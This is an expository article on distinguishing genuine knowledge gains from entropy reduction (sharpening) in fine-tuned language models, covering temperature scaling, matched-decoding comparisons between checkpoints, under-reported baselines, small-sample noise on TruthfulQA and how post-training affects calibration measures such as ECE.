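# Telling knowledge gains from entropy reduction in fine-tuned language models

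## Knowledge, access and entropy: what fine-tuning can change

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers first pretrain the network on a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it, which in the broad sense means training it further to follow instructions, answer questions and solve problems. Fine-tuning often both increases the number of questions the model answers correctly and concentrates its probability on fewer answers.

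A model's score can rise just because its output becomes less random. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question with 60% probability and two wrong answers with 20% each. Training that makes the output less random by favoring the most likely answer will raise the score on that question, even if it adds no fact or method that the model lacked. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet et al., 2026) makes the general point that a rise in average performance is not enough to tell how a model improved. How it improved matters to anyone who can run the model several times on a task. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng et al., 2026) compared 14 pairs of models, from before and after fine-tuning, on tasks that involve using tools. The later model was generally more accurate on a single try, but when each model had many tries, the later one often solved fewer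 of the tasks.

### Probabilities, entropy and temperature

A program generates a response by drawing one token from the model's probabilities, adding it to the text and running the model again. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible outputs. For outputs with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, measured in bits. It is zero when one output has all the probability and 2 bits when four outputs share it equally. A low-entropy distribution is also called peaked.

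Temperature (T) is a setting that the user or developer chooses for decoding, the process of generating text. The network gives each token a score, called a logit, and the program divides the logits by T before turning them into probabilities. This is the same as raising each original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they add up to 1. T = 0.5 therefore squares the probabilities before rescaling, which makes the distribution more peaked, while a T above 1 flattens it. The limit as T approaches 0 is greedy decoding, in which the program always takes the most probable next token.

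*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that, for a single choice among fixed options, changing the temperature never changes which option is most probable. Lowering the temperature reduces entropy, unless all the options are equally probable, in which case entropy stays the same. Among all distributions with a given entropy, the one produced by changing the temperature is the closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. A temperature change is therefore the smallest change that accounts for a given drop in entropy, so it is sensible to rule it out before crediting training with anything more.

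Post-training is all training after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example responses. Preference training uses judgements about which of two responses is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those judgements to train a separate reward model, which then scores the language model's responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the judged pairs. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that a program confirms are correct, such as the right result of a calculation or code that passes its tests.

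To judge what one of these steps did, an evaluator needs the original model, which is the checkpoint (saved copy) from just before the step. An original model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. Often the original model has been through one or two earlier stages, and its entropy may be low before the step begins.

### Three explanations of a higher score

Sharpening moves probability towards outputs that the original model already ranked high, without changing their order. Lowering the sampling temperature does this while leaving the network's weights alone, and training can do it by changing them. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, write one form of the sharpened distribution as proportional to p^α, where p is the original model's probability for a response and α is greater than 1. The formula does not depend on whether a response is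 correct. Strong enough sharpening therefore makes the right answer more likely only when it is already the model's most probable answer, and less likely otherwise.

In an access gain, the original model held the correct answer but ranked it low, and the fine-tuned model gives it reliably. New knowledge is a stronger claim. It means the fine-tuned model can give a correct answer that no reasonable method could have drawn from the original model.

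That definition needs the word "reasonable" because a language model gives some probability to practically every sequence of tokens, so strictly speaking no answer is ever out of its reach. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) define a model's "accessible support" as the set of behaviours it can practically produce within finite budgets for sampling, search and training. Training that reweights behaviours inside that set is capability elicitation, which covers both sharpening and access gains, while training that enlarges the set is capability creation. They warn that access gains are especially easy to misread, because a benchmark score can rise substantially when a rare correct answer becomes common.

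Li and Liu also argue that the name of the training method does not determine whether it adds new solutions or amplifies existing ones. Supervised fine-tuning can introduce solutions from a stronger model or a search procedure that the original model would hardly ever have produced, while reinforcement learning may only amplify what the model already had. Matrenok and colleagues use "sharpening" more broadly, for any concentration of probability on solutions that are already readily available, whether or not it preserves the order of the answers.

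### Three questions, worked through

Suppose a test has three questions, each with one right answer and two wrong ones. On the first question, the original model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and each wrong answer 0.2. On the second, it gives the right answer 0.5 and the wrong answers 0.3 and 0.2. On the third, it gives the right answer 0.3 and the wrong answers 0.5 and 0.2, so its most probable answer is wrong.

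The table compares this model with two altered versions. The first squares and rescales every probability, as at T = 0.5. The second changes only the third question, giving the right answer a probability of 0.5 and the leading wrong answer 0.3.

| | Original model | Sharpened (T = 0.5) | Access gain on question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, question 1 | 60% | 81.8% | 60% |
| Right answer, question 2 | 50% | 65.8% | 50% |
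| Right answer, question 3 | 30% | 23.7% | 50% |
| Mean accuracy when sampling | 46.7% | 57.1% | 53.3% |
| Accuracy of the top answer | 66.7% | 66.7% | 100% |
| Mean entropy | 1.45 bits | 1.11 bits | 1.45 bits |

Squaring the answer probabilities and renormalizing them raises the sampled score by more than ten points. On the first question, the right answer's probability becomes 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.818. On the third question, the right answer becomes less likely. Always choosing the most likely answer gets two of the three questions right both before and after squaring. Lower temperatures would raise the sampled score towards a limit of 66.7%, because the right answer is the most likely one on only two of the three questions.

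The sampled score in the last column can be misleading. The model with the access gain is the only one of the three that ranks the right answer first for every question, but it scores 53.3% when sampled, which is lower than the model that was only sharpened. Its entropy is unchanged because the third question has the same three probabilities, assigned to different answers.

If one answer is more probable than another, raising both probabilities to the same positive power leaves it ahead, even if the temperature differs from question to question. Sharpening over answers therefore keeps their order, so a changed top answer needs another explanation. The change is not necessarily an improvement. Training can move a wrong answer to the top as easily as a right one, and a trivial shift in the weights can swap two answers that are nearly tied. The changes are evidence of improvement only if swaps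 from wrong to right clearly outnumber swaps from right to wrong.

Reinforcement learning might bring about the swap on question 3. For language models, its usual objective combines a reward R with a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original model. In the best solution, the new probability of a response is proportional to p × exp(R/β). Suppose the right answer gets a reward of 1, the wrong ones get 0, and β is 1. The right answer's weight rises from 0.3 to 0.3 × 2.718 = 0.815 while the others stay at 0.5 and 0.2, so after rescaling it has 54% of the probability. Li and Liu show that a rare answer overtakes a common one once its advantage in reward, divided by β, exceeds the gap between their log-probabilities. Unlike raising p to a power, multiplying it by exp(R/β) uses information about which answer is right.

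Training can reward only responses that the model produces, which probably limits access gains. Suppose the right answer to a fourth question has a probability of one in a million. Under the same formula, a small enough β would still make it the most likely answer, but a thousand samples have only about a 0.1% chance of containing it. Somebody has to supply the answer, or a search or a tool has to find it.

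Supervised fine-tuning on facts does give the model the answers, and one experiment shows it both improving access to existing knowledge and adding new knowledge. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on 800 medical terms and their catalogue numbers in the Human Phenotype Ontology (ataxia, for instance, is HP:0001251). Before training, greedy decoding gave the right number for 22 terms, or 2.8%. The researchers then drew 50 samples per term at T = 1 and counted a fact as latent knowledge if at least one sample was right. After 20 passes through the training data, the model had learned 71.9% of the pairs. It had learned 98.4% of the pairs with latent knowledge, taking 2.9 passes on average, and 69.7% of the rest, taking 11.4 passes on average.

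Those percentages imply that only about 8% of the terms were in the latent group. Most of the gain therefore came from facts that had not appeared in any of the 50 samples, which looks like new knowledge. But some of these facts might have appeared with more samples, since a right answer with a probability of 1% has a 60% chance of never appearing in 50.

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) grades facts by whether greedy decoding gives the right answer always, sometimes or never when the worked examples in the prompt vary. If a model is only sometimes right about a fact, its top answer depends on which examples the prompt contains, so someone comparing models with a single prompt could mistake sensitivity to the examples for a change in knowledge.

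### Tokens, responses and answers

Temperature behaves less simply in real responses, which run to many tokens, than in the single choice from a short list considered so far. Decoding software applies the temperature to each token in turn, because sharpening the distribution over whole responses exactly would require summing over every possible response. Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023), in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, call the usual procedure "myopic".

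Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that the two operations differ and illustrate it with a vocabulary of two tokens, a and b. The response probabilities, rescaled to add up to 100%, are 44% for ab, 28% each for ba and bb, and zero for aa. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses raises ab to 56%, but squaring the probabilities token by token lowers it to 39%. Two responses begin with b, so it is the more likely first token, at 56%, and a lower temperature favours it further without accounting for what can follow. Greedy decoding always starts with b, so it never produces ab, the most probable response.

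Extending the example shows why this matters for judging knowledge. Suppose ab is a worked solution that ends in the answer 12, and ba and bb are two ways of arriving at 15. The original model answers 15 on 56% of tries. If we sharpen the model by squaring the probabilities of its whole responses, it answers 12 on 56% of tries. This reverses the ranking of the answers without changing the ranking of the responses. The rule that a changed top answer needs an explanation other than sharpening therefore applies directly to multiple-choice questions and other one-step answers. For long worked solutions, an evaluator first has to check whether sharpening the original model's responses would have produced the same change. Power sampling, which Karan and Du propose, approximates this sharpening.

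Lowering the temperature does not always lower the entropy of a model's responses. Mattei and Loureiro construct a two-token model in which one first token leads to a nearly certain second token, and the other, slightly more probable, leads to a choice between two almost equally likely second tokens. Lowering the temperature makes the more probable first token more common, so the second token is uncertain more often. With their numbers, the entropy of the whole response rises from about 1.52 bits at T = 0.5 to 1.55 bits at T = 0.1. They leave open how much this matters in full-sized language models, but it is a reason to measure the entropy of responses directly instead of inferring it from the temperature setting.

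### An early case: gender bias at a lower temperature

People have confused what a model has learned with how peaked its output is since at least 2022. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), one of the first large studies of RLHF, describes an example in an appendix on gender bias.

They used 76 occupations and 12 pairs of gendered terms, such as "lady" and "gentleman", and had each model complete sentences of the form "For work, the lady is a …". For each occupation they took the logarithm of the ratio between its probability after the female term and its probability after the male one, and averaged this over the 12 pairs. The overall bias score was the mean size of these averages, ignoring their sign. RLHF models scored higher than the context-distilled models from which their training had started. (Context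 distillation trains a model to reproduce, without any prompt, the probabilities that a pretrained model computes when a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour comes first.)

Bai and colleagues suggest, as a rough, heuristic explanation, that the result reflects lower entropy rather than stereotypes learned from human feedback. RLHF had greatly lowered the entropy of the models' output, and a low-entropy model behaves somewhat like an ordinary one at a temperature below 1. In their phrase, RLHF had lowered the "effective temperature". Since temperature raises probabilities to the power 1/T, it multiplies the logarithm of a ratio by about 1/T. If "nurse" is four times as probable after one term as after the other, at T = 0.6 it becomes about ten times as probable, though no association in the model has changed. At T of about 0.6, the context-distilled models had bias scores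 very similar to those of the RLHF models.

Matching one summary score is weak evidence on its own, because T was free to vary and some temperature would probably have matched almost any increase. The explanation is more convincing because the statistical errors of the RLHF scores grew along with the scores, as the 1/T rule predicts, and because the biases of the two kinds of model were very strongly correlated across the 76 occupations. It also explains why bias appeared to grow with model size, since the larger models had gone through more RLHF training. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), a later paper from the same line of work, connects this result with a similar finding about confidence, in which a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected the confidence of RLHF models.

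The higher score is still real, and someone who samples from the RLHF model at the default setting will see more stereotyped sentences. The entropy explanation is about why this happens, which affects how to fix it. A developer who believed that the feedback data had taught the bias would mistakenly search that data for the cause.

### Why low entropy is not a fault in itself

Randomness in a model's output is a poor way to express doubt, so a good model need not keep its entropy high, and post-training does not necessarily damage a model by making its answers less random.

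Suppose two models each assign an 80% probability to a claim, and a user asks whether it is true. The first model answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time. The entropy of its replies is 0.72 bits, and their proportions match its uncertainty, but a user who asks once gets a "yes" or "no" with no sign of doubt. Over many such claims, if 80% are true, its replies will be right 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The second model always answers "probably", so its replies have zero entropy. It is also more honest than the first, because every user learns roughly how likely the claim is to be true.

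Experimental evidence supports the idea that a model can learn to answer in this way. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained a GPT-3 model to state its confidence in words with each answer, such as "90% confidence". The stated levels were well calibrated, meaning that they closely matched how often the answers were right. On questions unlike those in training, the match was moderate.

A third model might always answer "yes". Its entropy is also zero, and it is right 80% of the time, more often than the model that samples its replies, but its output expresses no doubt. The model that always answers "probably" has the same entropy, so a drop in entropy after fine-tuning could mean either that the model now states its uncertainty in words or that it no longer expresses it. Peaked output also makes repeated sampling less useful, which is a separate problem from honesty. A user who wants ten different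 story ideas, or who plans to sample many solutions and take a majority vote, gets little from a second sample that nearly repeats the first.

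## Comparing two models at matched decoding settings

If fine-tuning has only made a model's output more peaked, lowering the original model's temperature should reproduce most of the gain. An evaluator can check this by running both models on the same questions at several temperatures. This takes far less compute than training, but the result depends on details that many published comparisons don't control for.

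### Setting up the comparison

The evaluator first needs the checkpoints from before and after the training step, in a form that gives token probabilities as well as text. Text is enough to compute accuracy, but measuring entropy properly requires the probabilities. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) always compute entropy from the unmodified probabilities (T = 1), even when they sample at another temperature. For matching two models, it makes more sense to apply the temperature before computing entropy, because the samples come from the modified probabilities.

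The prompt, the chat template (the standard text that marks off the user's message), the length limit and the grading method should also be the same for both models. Even so, a shared prompt can favour one model. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave both models either the prompt used in reinforcement learning or the test's default prompt, with no worked examples. A prompt used in training probably favours the model trained with it. It is safer to report a second result in which each model gets its best format.

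Length limits matter because training can change how much a model writes. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the average response grew from about 23,000 tokens to 43,000. A limit of 32,000 tokens would suit the original model but cut off many of the trained model's answers.

Before comparing two models, the evaluator should try to reproduce a known score. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) does this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model for mathematics. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the untrained model scored 50.25% at T = 1, against a published 49.6%. A large mismatch would have pointed to a fault in the prompt, the length limit or the program that extracts the answers.

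A single run of each model is rarely enough to compare them, because scores vary with the random seed. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models with 20 seeds each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. The variation was largest on small tests such as AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, where one more right answer adds 3.3 points. They recommend averaging at least ten runs.

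### Four ways to compare the models

The evaluator then runs greedy decoding on both models and samples from each at a range of temperatures. The results allow four comparisons.

| Comparison | Question it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding for both | Did training change the answer the model gives when nothing is random? | Nearly tied answers swap easily, and in long responses greedy decoding can miss the most probable one |
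| Same temperature | Which model does better at the setting people will use? | The fine-tuned model may already be more peaked, so the same setting does not mean the same randomness |
| Best temperature for each | Does a gain remain once the original model has had its decoding tuned? | Picking the temperature on the test questions themselves inflates the scores |
| Same entropy | Does a difference remain when both outputs are equally spread out? | Two models can have the same average entropy but be uncertain about different things |

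The three-question example from the previous section shows how matched comparisons work. At T = 1, the sharpened model beats the original by 10.4 points. Lowering the original's temperature to 0.5 gives both models the same entropy, 1.11 bits, and the gap disappears. The model with the access gain beats the original by 6.7 points at T = 1. Their entropies are already equal, so matching entropy does not change that gap. Under greedy decoding, the gap grows to 33 points.

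Comparing two models at the same temperature is a weak test because any sharpening from training combines with the temperature set at decoding. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had models write solutions to programming problems at one temperature, fine-tuned the models on those solutions, and then tested them at another temperature. In runs where they did not also exclude unlikely tokens, the product of the two temperatures accounted for about three quarters of the variation in scores. By the same logic, if training has already sharpened a model as much as T = 0.6 would, setting T = 0.6 at decoding gives an effective temperature of about 0.36.

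### How much temperature alone can change

For some models, lowering the temperature raises scores by as much as papers report from training. In *Sharpen Without Search*, lowering the temperature of the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B raised its score on MATH500 from 50.25% to 70.13% and on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 59.25% to 76.13%. For another base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, a lower temperature added only 0.6 points on MATH500 and 1.25 on GSM8K.

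The direction of the effect also varies. In tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, temperature shifted accuracy by up to 15 points, but higher temperatures tended to give better scores. Their nine models had already been fine-tuned for reasoning, which may explain the difference. An evaluator cannot apply one model's correction to another, so each model needs its own temperature sweep.

Some gains remain even when the original model is run at its best temperature. Zhang and colleagues raised Qwen3-30B-Instruct's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 42.4% to 55.3%. The original model scored between 41.3% and 43.5% across the temperatures they tried, so the trained model beat the original's best score by 11.8 points. Three other trained models beat their originals' best scores by 5.8, 2.2 and 1.1 points.

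However, this gain is poor evidence of new knowledge, because the model was trained on its own solutions and nobody had checked whether they were correct. Zhang and colleagues explain the gain by the structure of code. At some points in a program only one token is right, so any randomness does harm, while at others, such as the choice of algorithm, several tokens could begin a good solution, so variety helps. No single temperature is ideal for both, but training can sharpen the model's distribution where one token is right and leave it fairly broad where several are. So if a gain remains when each model is decoded at its best temperature, a uniform change of temperature can't explain it, but sharpening that varies from token to token still could.

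Small accuracy gains often disappear when both models are compared at the same decoding settings. Li and colleagues studied a method in which a frozen copy of the model is given the reference solution, and the model in training, which is given only the question, learns to match the copy's token probabilities. They tested the method on four sets of competition math problems, with eight samples per question. The table gives the change in average accuracy, in percentage points, at two decoding temperatures.

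| Model | Change at the lower temperature | Change at T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | +1.46 (T = 0.7) | −0.42 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +1.35 (T = 0.6) | −1.45 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | +1.35 (T = 0.6) | −3.86 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | −9.59 (T = 0.6) | −9.27 |

Three small gains became losses at T = 1.0. Both versions of Qwen3-1.7B did better at the higher temperature, but the original improved more, from 33.96% to 38.12%. Much of this could be noise. At the lower temperature, changing only the random seed moved the original from 33.96% to 35.31%, exactly the trained version's score, so neither the gain nor its reversal is reliable for this model. The loss of more than nine points for Qwen3-4B-Thinking is much more convincing, and it hardly changed with temperature.

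### Matching entropy

Yue and colleagues used entropy matching to investigate a side effect of reinforcement learning. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, and found that trained models did better than their original models with few samples but worse with many. Lower entropy was an obvious possible cause, since extra samples help less when a model repeats itself.

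To test this, Yue and colleagues kept the original model, Qwen2.5-7B, at T = 0.6 and raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy was about the same. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, the trained model's entropy was 0.22 at T = 0.6 and 0.47 at T = 0.9, close to the original's. At T = 0.9, its pass@k was slightly better than at T = 0.6 but still below the original's. They conclude that reduced entropy contributes to the narrowing but does not fully account for it.

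The conclusion is reasonable for this pair of models, but they were matched only loosely. A model could reach the same average token entropy by varying its wording while using the same method every time. Raising the temperature also does not change the ranking of next tokens, so an approach that training has pushed far down that ranking stays rare. Either effect could explain why equal entropy did not restore the original model's range of solutions.

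The test also concerns the loss at large k, not the gain on a single try. To test the gain, an evaluator would instead lower the original model's temperature until its entropy fell to the trained model's 0.22, then compare the two models' accuracy with one sample per problem. If the original matched the trained model's accuracy, lower entropy would be enough to explain the gain.

The shared temperature also matters. Yue and colleagues found that the original model became less coherent above T = 1.0, while the trained model stayed fairly stable. Comparing the models at T = 1.2 would therefore make the training look better than it was.

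### Sampling across several temperatures

Wu and colleagues tested whether sampling an original model at many temperatures would let it match a trained one. They compared Qwen3-4B with Polaris-4B-Preview, a version of Qwen3-4B trained by reinforcement learning, on the 30 questions of AIME 2025. They sampled the trained model at its recommended temperature of 1.4 and the original at temperatures from 0 to 1.4.

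Drawing more samples from the original model at a single temperature narrowed the gap but never closed it. Pooling its samples from all the temperatures closed the gap. Each model then left three questions unsolved, two of which were the same for both. The trained model was still well ahead on a single try.

Pooling temperatures also means drawing more samples, which could explain the improvement. Wu and colleagues tested this separately with Qwen3-4B. Increasing the number of samples per question from 1,024 to 13,312 at T = 0.7 solved no new questions, after they used GPT-5 to exclude right answers that came from faulty reasoning. Spreading a similar number of samples over different temperatures solved two more of the 30 questions.

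Two is a small number of questions, and individual results can be due to chance. In one example, the model solved a problem in 2 of 1,024 samples at T = 0.7 and in none at T = 0.9. Even if its true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, there would be about a 14% chance of all 1,024 samples failing at T = 0.9.

The comparison with Polaris was also uneven, because only the original model was sampled at many temperatures. A sweep might have let the trained model solve more questions too. Still, the original model can solve some questions at one temperature that it seems unable to solve at another, so an evaluator should try several temperatures before concluding that training added the answer.

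### Original models that scored too low

A gain can also look large because researchers measured the original model badly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) audited seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning and concluded that the papers had significantly under-reported the original models' scores. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the original had in other researchers' tests. The audit lists unsuitable prompt formats, programs that failed to recognise correct answers, poor temperature settings and different length limits as likely causes. Fixing these raises the original model's score without any training.

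The best-known paper in the audit was *Spurious Rewards*, which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards. It reports that the model's MATH500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for training with correct rewards. It gives the original model's score as about 49%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3%. Measured from 64.3%, the gain would be only about 6 points with random rewards and about 14 with correct rewards.

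That subtraction is unfair because the scores before and after training come from different test set-ups. A reader of the LessWrong version of the audit pointed out that a better set-up might add the same 15 points to both models. Chandak and colleagues agreed that re-testing both would be ideal, but as far as they knew, the research teams had not released their trained checkpoints. The audit therefore shows that the evidence for the gains was weak, but it can't establish whether the gains were real.

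Decoding and prompting could produce a 15-point error in this model. Lowering its temperature added 20 points in *Sharpen Without Search*, and changing only the prompt added 19.4 points over the default in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*.

The published version of *Spurious Rewards* traces the effect of random rewards to a rule in the training algorithm that limits how far each update can move a probability. This rule can amplify behaviours the model already favoured even when the rewards carry no information, so the gain would be a form of sharpening. *Reasoning or Memorization* raises the separate problem that the pretraining data of the Qwen2.5 models may have included test questions. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards steadily improved the model beyond its original performance.

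Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested both models where developers had released the weights, tuning the decoding settings for each. The gains of the three Open-RS models largely disappeared. They scored between 28.9% and 31.3% on AIME 2024, against 28.7% for the model they started from, with standard deviations of at least 4.6 points. Other gains remained. DeepScaleR, which other researchers trained from the same starting model, reached 37.0% and also improved on other tests. On MATH500, reinforcement learning with the Oat-Zero method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 64.3% to 79.4%.

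### When the original checkpoint is missing

If a developer releases only the fine-tuned model, outsiders cannot run greedy decoding on the original model, sweep its temperature or measure its entropy. Raising the fine-tuned model's temperature does not recover the original model's distribution, because it cannot undo a change that fine-tuning made to the ranking of the answers.

Published scores for the original model are a poor substitute for testing it, because evaluation settings vary widely. Hochlehnert and colleagues list the settings that developers of 21 reasoning models used for AIME 2024. Where the developers gave them, temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.7, length limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, and the number of runs from 1 to 64. Without the original model, an outsider can still measure the released model's accuracy and how peaked its output distribution is, but cannot tell how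 much of either came from the last training step.

Many commercial services return text without full token probabilities. For short answers, an evaluator can estimate entropy by asking the same question many times and counting how often each reply appears. This does not work for long solutions, since almost every sample is different.

### Small samples and overlapping data in TruthfulQA

For factual questions, the gains in dispute are often only a few points, so the size of the test matters even more. In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Sun (2026) examined methods meant to make models more truthful. Most change how the program picks tokens, and a few train a small add-on to the model. Sun tested them mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Another language model judged whether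 each answer was both truthful and informative.

On a sample of 100 questions, greedy decoding scored 59%, sampling at T = 0.3 scored 61%, and the best trained add-on scored 60%. Lower entropy cannot explain the two-point gain at T = 0.3, because greedy decoding is less random. Chance is a better explanation, since the gain fell to 1.0 point on all 817 questions, with 61 answers changing from wrong to right and 53 from right to wrong.

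Asking the model to criticise and revise its own answer produced the largest gain on the 100 questions, 12.0 points. On the full test it added 3.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 5.6). The best add-on went from 1.0 point above greedy decoding to 2.0 points below it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Sun calculates that the full test has a detection limit of 4.8 points, meaning that a method needs a true effect of that size to have an 80% chance of producing a statistically significant result. Smaller effects can reach significance, as the 3.1 points did, but a study of this size will often miss them and tend to overestimate those it detects.

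The limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions. If answers vary just as much from question to question, a test with 100 questions has a limit of nearly 14 points, so even the 12-point gain was below it. Reliably detecting a 2-point gain would take about 4,700 questions, almost six times as many as TruthfulQA contains.

The choice of judge model can matter more than the method. With one judge, the best add-on was 1 point better than greedy decoding. It was 3 points worse with the same judge and a different prompt, and 21 points worse with a second judge. Evaluators who use a model for grading should therefore repeat the comparison with at least one other judge.

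Overlap between training and test questions may also cause false gains. In Sun's main comparison, an add-on gained 7.5 points when 27% of the test questions were in its training data, but only 1.0 point when trained on a different set of questions. Memorised answers would explain the difference. However, in a follow-up experiment in the same paper, scores fell by 1.5 points at 27% overlap and rose by 1.5 points with none. It is therefore unclear how much overlap inflates scores on TruthfulQA. Testing on questions absent from the training data avoids the problem.

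## What post-training does to calibration

A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. Comparing scores before and after training shows whether the model answers more questions correctly, and comparing calibration shows whether its confidence rose by a matching amount. Confidence and accuracy rise together when training adds knowledge and keeps calibration intact, but when training only sharpens the output, confidence rises while the accuracy of the top answer stays about the same.

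OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) is an early and well-known example of calibration getting worse after post-training. It plotted the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions against its accuracy. The pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the match was much weaker after post-training.

Few developers have published such a comparison since. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviews the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and finds no calibration results in any of them. Most of the evidence therefore comes from smaller open models, for which anyone can download the checkpoints from before and after post-training.

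### Expected calibration error

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator records the model's confidence in each answer and whether the answer is right, then sorts the answers into M bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width. The formula is

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

where N is the number of answers, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share of those that are right and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. An ECE of 0.1 means that confidence and accuracy differ by ten percentage points on average.

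Suppose a model answers 100 questions with two options each. It gives its preferred option a probability of 0.6 on 50 questions, 0.7 on 30 and 0.9 on 20. It is right on 60%, 70% and 90% of the questions in these groups, so its ECE is zero. The table shows what happens if we square its probabilities and rescale them to sum to 1, as a temperature of 0.5 would.

| Questions in bin | Share right | Original confidence | Sharpened confidence | Gap after sharpening | Contribution to ECE |
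|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60% | 0.600 | 0.692 | 0.092 | 0.046 |
| 30 | 70% | 0.700 | 0.845 | 0.145 | 0.043 |
| 20 | 90% | 0.900 | 0.988 | 0.088 | 0.018 |
| All 100 | 69% | 0.690 | 0.797 | | 0.107 |

The preferred options have not changed, so accuracy is still 69%, but ECE has risen from 0 to 0.107. We should expect lower entropy alone to raise ECE, so a higher ECE after post-training is not evidence that the model knows less.

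ECE depends on how the evaluator draws the bins. A model could also reach a perfect ECE by reporting 69% confidence in every answer, which would not help a user decide which answers to trust. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), penalises this. In the example, the Brier score is 0.201 for the original model, 0.213 for the sharpened one and 0.214 for a constant 69%.

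AUROC measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.63 both before and after sharpening, because sharpening keeps the confidences in the same order. For the constant 69% confidence it is 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

### Three ways to measure confidence

ECE needs a confidence value for every answer. There are three common ways to obtain one, and they can disagree about the same model.

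Token probability comes directly from the network. On a multiple-choice question, it is the probability of the chosen letter. For longer answers, multiplying the token probabilities would penalise length, so researchers often take their geometric mean, the nth root of the product for n tokens. This can make an answer look more certain than it is, because the later tokens of a name are often nearly certain once the model has produced the first, and they raise the mean. A three-token answer with a geometric mean of 0.95, for example, has a total probability of 0.86.

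Measuring confidence by how often sampled responses agree in meaning avoids the dependence on wording. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 responses to each question at temperature 1 and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They defined confidence as the share of responses in the largest group. The drawback is that the model has to answer every question 50 times.

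Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, either as a percentage or in words such as "somewhat high". It is the only kind of confidence ordinary users can see. A related measure, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to the token "true" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct.

A pretrained model's calibration error can vary widely with how its confidence is measured. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and counted its confidence in all four options. ECE was 0.066 with the probabilities of the answer letters, 0.191 with P(True) and 0.348 with stated percentages. Researchers who call pretrained models well calibrated are usually referring to token probabilities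 or agreement among samples. A comparison of two checkpoints has to use the same confidence measure and the same version of ECE for both.

### Instruction tuning or preference training

Researchers disagree about which stage of post-training harms calibration. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) blamed instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on instructions paired with good responses. They trained LLaMA-7B for three passes (epochs) over either Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses that a GPT model generated from 175 seed tasks, or OpenAssistant, a set of conversations that volunteers wrote. They then measured token-probability ECE on ordinary text, the names of people and things in Wikipedia articles, and MMLU.

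Calibration generally got worse with each epoch of fine-tuning, and training on Alpaca harmed it most. Zhu and colleagues suggest that Alpaca's repetitive content was responsible. On MMLU, one epoch of training on OpenAssistant improved calibration, but later epochs worsened it. Reinforcement learning applied to the Alpaca model caused no significant further harm.

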